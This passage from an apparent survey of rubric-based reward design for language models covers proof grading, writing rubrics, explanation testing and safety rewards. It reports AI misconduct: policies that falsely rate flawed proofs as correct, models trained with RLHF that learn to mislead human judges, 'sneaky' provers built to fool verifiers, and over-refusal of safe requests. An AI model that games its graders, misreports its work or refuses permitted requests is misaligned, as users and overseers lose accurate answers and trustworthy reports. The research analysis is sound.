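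A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the fault and 0 if it rates the proof as correct. Before this change, the policy tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the grader could easily find errors.

The formula rewards agreement with the grader, though, which isn't quite the same as honesty. Suppose a policy has written a flawed proof, the grader will give it either 0 or 1, and the checking model approves the self-assessment either way. If the grader misses the flaw with probability $q$, claiming success earns $0.24q$ from the self-assessment and admitting the flaw earns $0.24(1-q)$. Claiming success earns more once $q$ is above one half, so honest self-assessment depends on a grader that catches most errors.

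As the policy improves, its errors become harder to find. Shao and colleagues keep the grader up to date by running it many times on each new proof and having the checking model examine the faults it reports. If the checking model confirms enough of the harshest critiques, the proof gets the mark those critiques gave it. If none of the reported faults is real, it gets 1. This process replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that these marks agreed well with experts' marks but give no figures.

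The final results are much stronger evidence than scores from the training grader because mathematicians marked them. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This required a large search, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 critiques of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. The paper doesn't separate the effect of checking critiques from that of the rest of the system.

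Proofs suit rubric grading because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. The marks don't measure whether a particular reader could follow the proof.

### Teaching a rubric to prefer experts

Writing a section of a research paper has no comparable standard, and a rubric for it can reward the wrong kind of completeness. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then judged the replacements against the originals, with each model seeing every pair in both orders. They preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With rubrics written by a standard method, the machine-written sections scored higher than the originals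 every time.

These rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, but had no criterion for whether the section served its purpose. A model could meet the criteria by summarizing the whole paper in the introduction, while a human author lost points for leaving details to later sections.

To correct this, Li and colleagues assumed that the expert's version should win and searched for rubrics under which it did. They didn't edit the rubrics directly. They revised the prompt that tells a model how to write a rubric for a given paper:

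1. A model uses the prompt to write rubrics, and a judge scores the human and machine-written sections.
2. Another model sees the prompt, the average gap between human and machine scores, and the cases where the machine won. It proposes a revision to widen the gap.
3. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers keep the best version. A length limit prevents the prompt from just accumulating requirements.

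The experiment used 13 papers, eight for revision and five for validation. On the validation papers, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the average machine score fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new criteria were much the same for every paper, and rewarded sections that served their own purpose and were selective and concise.

That seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that criteria written for each prompt work better than a fixed list. But any capable model can cover a paper's content, so checking coverage no longer separates good sections from bad ones. Graders can separate them by judging which material was selected, and the same criteria for selection apply to most papers.

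The method's weak point is that it assumes the expert's version is better. If it isn't, the search finds criteria that reward human habits. The revising model was told to look for quality instead of superficial signs of authorship, but no experiment tested whether it succeeded, and no human judges checked whether the originals were better than the machine-written sections.

Other evidence on this assumption is mixed. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports a Harvard study that compared human and AI-written reviews of scholarly papers. An AI judge preferred the AI's review in every pair, and three former journal editors preferred it in 87% of their judgements on ten pairs. Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish* describes a researcher who edited an AI-written paper line by line to make it more readable. Several AI models told him that his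 version was far worse. He disagreed, but he was judging his own edit, so the case doesn't show who was right.

Li and colleagues next trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. After a period of training, they searched for new rubrics that exposed the model's remaining faults, then trained on those as well. They kept a third set of rubrics for testing only. GPT-5.6 applied all three sets, with scores scaled so that the human originals get 10:

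| Writer | First rubrics (used in training) | Second rubrics (used in training) | Third rubrics (test only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The report ranks writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained Qwen model first with 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. That lead comes from the first rubrics, on which only Qwen had trained. The two are level on the third rubrics, although these may underrate Qwen because the search targeted its faults. Oddly, most of the models in the full comparison scored above the human originals on the second rubrics, which is the problem the method is meant to fix.

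Results for other kinds of writing varied. One round of the method raised the model's score for continuing stories from 2.8 to 8.2, but its score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker Wikipedia result partly to the training judge. The task may also have contributed, since the model had to write each section from only a title and a heading, and a rubric can't supply facts the model hasn't learned.

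For the human check, the researchers made 38 blind judgements. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers, and in 19 of 20 on stories. Even with so few judgements, chance is unlikely to explain these results. But the judges had designed the training and might have recognised its effects. They also never compared the trained model with the expert originals or with a stronger model. The check therefore supports the claim that training improved a 27-billion-parameter model, but does not show whether the model reached an expert's level.

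Jason Weston, one of the senior researchers, nevertheless announced that the team had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). "Slop" is a popular name for low-quality AI text. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of it in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. People's yes-or-no judgements of slop were partly subjective, though they correlated with qualities such as coherence and relevance.

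### Explanations that convince

When a judge prefers fluent text, training pushes the policy to sound right, and human judges have the same effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used human preferences to train models to answer questions about long texts and to program. The models became better at convincing people who had limited time to check their answers, but not better at the tasks, and people approved more of their wrong answers.

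Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to train a large model to write explanations that people can check. They trained it to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a small model would accept. They also trained it in a "sneaky" role to write wrong solutions that would fool the small model, and trained the small model to resist them. As training progressed, the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge accurately, while the sneaky ones became harder.

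Later work suggests that the problem persists with better judges. AIgazine describes a Meta study in which a Llama model trained with a judge that reasons before scoring reached 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. Models trained this way could still write text that misled other LLM judges, so a high score doesn't prove quality, even when it comes from a judge that wasn't used in training.

An approval rate doesn't measure whether an explanation is informative or only persuasive. Suppose readers see equal numbers of right and wrong answers, each with an explanation. Before training, they accept 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After training, they accept 90% and 60%, respectively. Approval rises from 50% to 75%, but the share of answers that readers judge correctly falls from 70% to 65%.

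Informative explanations widen the gap between how often readers accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, but here the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. This gap is the same quantity as $1-f-m$ for an LLM judge, with the reader as the grader. Measuring it requires explanations of wrong answers, so a test that shows readers only correct answers can't detect persuasion.

### Testing explanations on readers

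Graders can also test whether readers understood an explanation, most directly by having them answer a new question without the explanation in front of them. Asking readers whether they understood gives much weaker evidence, because a confident explanation can make them think they understood when they didn't.

A question that tests an explanation has to be new to the reader and depend on the part of the explanation that matters. For example, a grader could ask someone who has read about the seasons why a solar panel lying flat in Paris produces less power at noon in January than in July. An explanation of how steeper sunlight concentrates on less ground would help the reader answer much more than one that mentioned only the tilt of the Earth's axis. A question about the angle of the tilt wouldn't separate the two explanations, since both give it. Some readers will already know the physics,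 so the test also needs a group that reads no explanation.

Completeness can be tested in a similar way if the explanation is meant to help someone do something. A reader following instructions for repairing a bicycle will get stuck at a missing step, which an expert grader might overlook because they already know it. Checking whether an explanation is true still requires a reference answer or someone who knows the subject, because a reader can understand a false explanation perfectly and answer new questions consistently with it.

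Readers can provide some evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions. For example, if a model says it simplified 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, a reader would expect it to simplify 17/68 by dividing by 17. A wrong answer would suggest that the explanation doesn't describe a method the model reliably uses, but a right answer wouldn't prove the explanation faithful, since the model might have recalled that answer too. The researchers found that explanations people considered plausible were not reliably better for making predictions, so a criterion for plausibility is a poor substitute for this test.

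These tests are too slow to supply the reward for every response, because detecting a rise in readers' success from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 readers in each group. Simulated readers, like simulated pupils, would be faster but may already know what the explanation is supposed to teach.

A more practical use is to test the criteria themselves. Researchers could write pairs of explanations that differ on one criterion, such as whether they connect the tilt to the heating of the ground, and give each version to a different group. If both groups do equally well on the solar panel question, the test gives no evidence that meeting the criterion helps readers understand, and a developer would need another reason to give it a large weight.

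## Grading safe refusal and partial help

Although researchers can test an explanation on readers, developers can't run an experiment to find out whether an answer about a dangerous subject leads to harm, so they have to grade the reply itself. The simplest method is to label each request "comply" or "refuse" and reward replies that match the label.

### Four replies to one request

Suppose a user writes, "My mother is in hospital and has forgotten her email password. How do I get into her account?" This may be true, or the user may want to read someone else's email. The policy generates four replies:

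1. A step-by-step method for getting past the account's security checks.
2. "I can't help with that."
3. "I can't tell whose account this is, so I won't explain how to get past its security. But your mother can probably reset the password from her own phone. If she's too ill, ask the email provider what it needs from a relative with legal authority."
4. "Reading other people's email is a crime and a betrayal of trust. Ask yourself why you want to do this."

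If the label is "refuse", replies 2 and 4 earn the reward and reply 1 earns nothing, and a "comply" label reverses this. Under both labels, the lecture earns as much as the short refusal. Reply 3 is the best, but it fits neither label because it declines one part of the request and helps with another.

Rewarding a model only for safety encourages over-refusal, where the model refuses safe requests. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this "criterion bleeding", because the model meets one criterion at the expense of another.

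### Rule-based rewards

Human preferences don't reliably prevent over-refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI model that learned to refuse every safe request it was tested on. Annotators had ranked several replies to each training request, but only a third of the safe requests had a refusal among the low-ranked replies. The reward model therefore scored refusals almost as highly as helpful replies. This happened even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

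Their alternative was an early rubric reward:

1. A written policy gives each category of request an ideal type of response. A request for malware should get a "hard refusal", a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who wants to harm themselves should get a "soft refusal" that acknowledges their feelings. A request to classify a hateful text should get full help.
2. A language model judges yes-or-no propositions about the reply, such as whether it contains an apology, judgmental language or disallowed content. The reward uses the model's probability of answering "yes".
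3. Rules rank combinations of these propositions. For a hard refusal, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above compliance.
4. A model writes four sample replies to each request. If the request calls for a hard refusal, one sample is a perfect refusal, two are flawed refusals and one contains the disallowed content.
5. A program fits the weights so that the total reward ranks the samples in the right order.

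The total reward for a reply is

$$R = R_{\text{help}}+\sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a preference reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each $\phi_i$ is a proposition's probability or the probability that the reply belongs to one of the ranked classes. If sample $a$ should rank above sample $b$, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\max(0,\;1+R_b-R_a)$$

The loss is zero once $a$ leads by at least 1 point. If $a$ leads by only 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and the program adjusts the weights to widen the gap. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

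The researchers then compared three versions of a large model. Members of the team judged replies to 353 requests without knowing which version had written them. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged replies to a separate set of 790 unsafe requests.

| Safety training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Safe according to Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
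| Human preferences, after correcting the data | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score. Rule-based rewards scored highest, at 97.1, against 91.7 for human preferences. But F1 gives the two columns equal weight. The model trained on human preferences was safer, and a developer who thought one unsafe reply was as bad as ten needless refusals would probably choose it.

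The choice of weights also traded needless refusals against disallowed content. In tests on a smaller model, the fitted weights led to needless refusals on 6.3% of safe requests and disallowed content in 5.5% of replies. With evenly spaced weights chosen by hand, these figures were 9.7% and 3.8%. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten changed them to 12.3% and 1.4%. (The paper's table appears to have two column headings swapped, so these figures follow the paper's text.) Weaker graders led to more needless refusals, while safety stayed about the same.

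Rule-based rewards can distinguish the lecture from the short refusal, because one proposition covers judgmental language. But someone has to choose the type of response in advance. If the email request is in a category that requires a hard refusal, the short refusal is ideal and reply 3 is too long.

Fitting the weights makes the sum rank the sample replies correctly, but during training the policy may produce a harmful reply that the helpfulness model scores far above any of the samples. That score could be high enough to outweigh the penalty.

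### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI's later method, safe-completion training, grades what the reply contains instead of whether it refused. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tune the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model then scores the reply's safety $s$, and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

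$$r=h\times s$$

A reply gets a safety score of 1 if it follows the safety policy, 0 if it severely violates it, and something in between if the violation is borderline. A reply is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it explains a refusal well or suggests a safe alternative.

The table applies this to the four replies about the email account. The helpfulness scores are converted from the four-point scale Yuan and colleagues use for evaluation. On that scale, a bare refusal gets the lowest rating and a reply that only teaches the user about safety gets the next lowest. The weighted sum, included for comparison, puts two thirds of the weight on helpfulness, as a rubric might if it had twice as many points for usefulness as for safety.

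| Reply | $s$ | $h$ | Weighted sum | Advantage with sum | Product | Advantage with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: full help | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.51 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 2: bare refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.52 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 3: partial help with a reason | 1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | +1.18 | 0.67 | +1.51 |
| 4: lecture | 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.17 | 0.33 | +0.30 |

Both rules reward reply 3 most, but the sum also reinforces the instructions for breaking into the account. The product discourages them.

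Much of this difference comes from the weights. If either score is 1, the product equals $s+h-1$, so an equally weighted sum would have given these four replies the same advantages. The product's benefit is that a safety score of 0 cancels all credit for helpfulness, even if the rubric has many more criteria for helpfulness than for safety.

The product gives the bare refusal and the break-in instructions the same reward, so a policy that produced only those two replies would not learn which is better. Giving credit for a well-explained refusal reduces this problem. The product also slightly reinforces the lecture, so a developer would still need a criterion against judgmental language.

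To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version with safe-completion training was safer than the other on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking, which also had this training, was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts than o3, which had learned to either comply or refuse. But GPT-5 Thinking and o3 also differ in design, training data and general ability.

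Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, compared the two controlled versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. The safe-completion model also had a third fewer replies that they rated clearly unsafe. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

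These results support the method as a whole but don't show how much multiplication contributed, because the two versions also learned from different example replies. Part of the gain in helpfulness also comes from how the scale is defined. On malicious prompts, the automated helpfulness rating of safe replies rose by more than 1 point out of 4, but the scale gives bare refusals the lowest rating, so a model that learns to add alternatives will score higher almost by definition.

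Other developers have moved in a similar direction. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cited by Yuan and colleagues, reports preferring replies that both follow policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method still refuses, but more constructively.

### Agents that act before they reply

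An AI agent can cause harm before it writes its final reply, for example by deleting a user's files. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the whole sequence of an agent's actions on four dimensions: whether the agent uses tools safely, gives them safe inputs, writes a safe final reply, and helps the user.

GPT-5.1 writes each task and its rubric. Programs check every kind of criterion except refusal, which a language model judges. Each of the four dimensions gets a score from −1 to 1 based on the share of its criteria met, and GRPO uses a weighted average of these scores as the reward. Some criteria are strict, but breaking one lowers only the score for its own dimension. If the weights are equal, an agent that uses a forbidden tool and scores −1 for tool use but 1 on everything else gets a reward of 0.5. An agent that does nothing unsafe but is completely unhelpful also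 gets 0.5.

Loye and colleagues compared this reward with a rule close to a refuse-or-comply label. The rule rewards the model on a harmful task only if it refuses without calling any tools, and on a benign task if it calls any tool. The risk score in the table averages four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. Tool accuracy measures whether the model calls functions correctly.

| Policy | Risk: before | Risk: rule | Risk: RUBAS | Tool accuracy: before | Tool accuracy: rule | Tool accuracy: RUBAS |
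|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 24.2 | 15.9 | 83.7 | 80.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 85.3 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | collapsed | 28.2 | 68.4 | collapsed | 71.0 |

"Collapsed" means the model produced repetitive text or stopped calling tools. This happened in three runs. RUBAS was clearly safer than the rule for the smallest Qwen model but only slightly safer for the larger one.

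In one example, a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most agents trained by other methods deleted files, while the one trained with RUBAS asked for confirmation. Asking for confirmation is an agent's equivalent of partial help, and a reward given only for refusing or for calling a tool would not encourage it.

Tool accuracy doesn't measure over-refusal, because an agent can call functions perfectly and still refuse harmless requests that sound risky. Over-refusal matters here because 85% of the training tasks were harmful and only 5% benign. When the researchers removed the criteria for safe tool inputs, the 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose by 6.2 points but its tool accuracy fell by 3.8, possibly because the safety benchmarks partly reward agents for doing less.

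### When refusal is the wrong response

If someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide, there may be no request to comply with, and a refusal could leave them without help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 models respond in such conversations. It evaluates existing models, so its results don't show what would happen if a model were trained on its rubrics. Its developers at Scale AI do not intend or license it as training data.

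Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. A language model drafted a rubric for each conversation from their notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. The final rubrics contain 6,901 criteria, with weights from 1 to 20. Three LLM judges vote on each criterion, and a weighted sum gives the score. The median model scored 71.4% and the best 88.4%.

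| Quality | Median model | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responds with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the user's distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offers steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Says it can't replace a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

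Models did well at avoiding harm and much worse at giving practical help. Of the replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis, 35.3% failed at least one criterion about resources. The help was usually incomplete, not absent, since 94.5% of the conversations in a sample of 200 of these failures still included some route to human help.

One of the models gave no response in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have passed the model each time it gave no response.

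DistressBench also suggests why an overall score may be a poor reward for such replies. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, each pairing one of the model's own that had failed a criterion with another that met it. The models usually preferred their own reply, but when they saw the criterion, they could usually tell which reply met it. Criteria with this pattern accounted for 85% of the weight the models had lost. A judge that gave only an overall score might therefore reinforce these omissions, which a judge with the rubric could catch. However, the models often defended what they had left out, and the experiment can't show whether they or the clinicians were right.

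A model could also easily raise some of its scores without giving better support. Longer replies tended to score higher, and a statistical adjustment for length moved the leading model from first place to seventh. The low score for disclaimers may not be a serious failing, because the rubric template called for a disclaimer criterion in every conversation, and a model could earn those points with boilerplate.

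Under this scoring, no single criterion can fail a reply outright. A reply that made a dangerous suggestion but met every other criterion would lose only the points for harmlessness, which are a small part of the total in most rubrics.

### Strict limits for severe harm

A critic might object that some harms are so severe that no amount of helpfulness should make up for them. A weighted sum lets helpfulness offset such harms, and the product prevents this only if the safety score is exactly 0. A fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, more than the lecture in the email example. If a grader scores a severe violation as borderline, training can therefore still reinforce it.

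One alternative is to set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* gives Safe RLHF as an example. Unlike a gate, which applies to each reply separately, Safe RLHF limits the average harm over many replies, so many harmless replies can still offset a rare, severely harmful one.

The usual reply to the critic is that strict limits bring back over-refusal. If a grader sometimes flags good answers near the limit, a policy can avoid the penalty by refusing. How likely this is depends on the grader's mistakes and the size of the penalty.

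Suppose a refusal earns 0, a safe and useful reply earns 0.67, and a dangerous reply earns 1 if the grader misses the danger. The grader misses 5% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 10% of the safe and useful ones. Any flagged reply loses $L$ points and earns nothing else. The average rewards are then

$$\text{dangerous: } 0.05-0.95L \qquad\qquad \text{safe and useful: } 0.60-0.10L$$

With no penalty, as in the product, the dangerous reply earns 0.05 on average, more than a refusal. Once $L$ is above about 0.05, the dangerous reply earns less than a refusal, while the safe and useful reply earns more than a refusal until $L$ reaches 6. So with these error rates, a wide range of penalties would discourage severe harm without making refusal the best choice.

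The range of workable penalties is much narrower for requests near the limit. If the grader wrongly flags half of safe and useful replies, any penalty above 0.67 makes refusal more rewarding than useful help. This favours reserving strict limits for a few severe harms that graders recognise reliably, such as detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, and using graded safety scores elsewhere.

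That conclusion is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. Mu and colleagues trained with a sum, as did Loye and colleagues, while Yuan and colleagues trained with a product, but none of them compared a sum, a product and a gate on otherwise identical models. To choose a penalty, a developer would also need the grader's error rate for each category of harm, and those rates can change with the wording of the grader's instructions.
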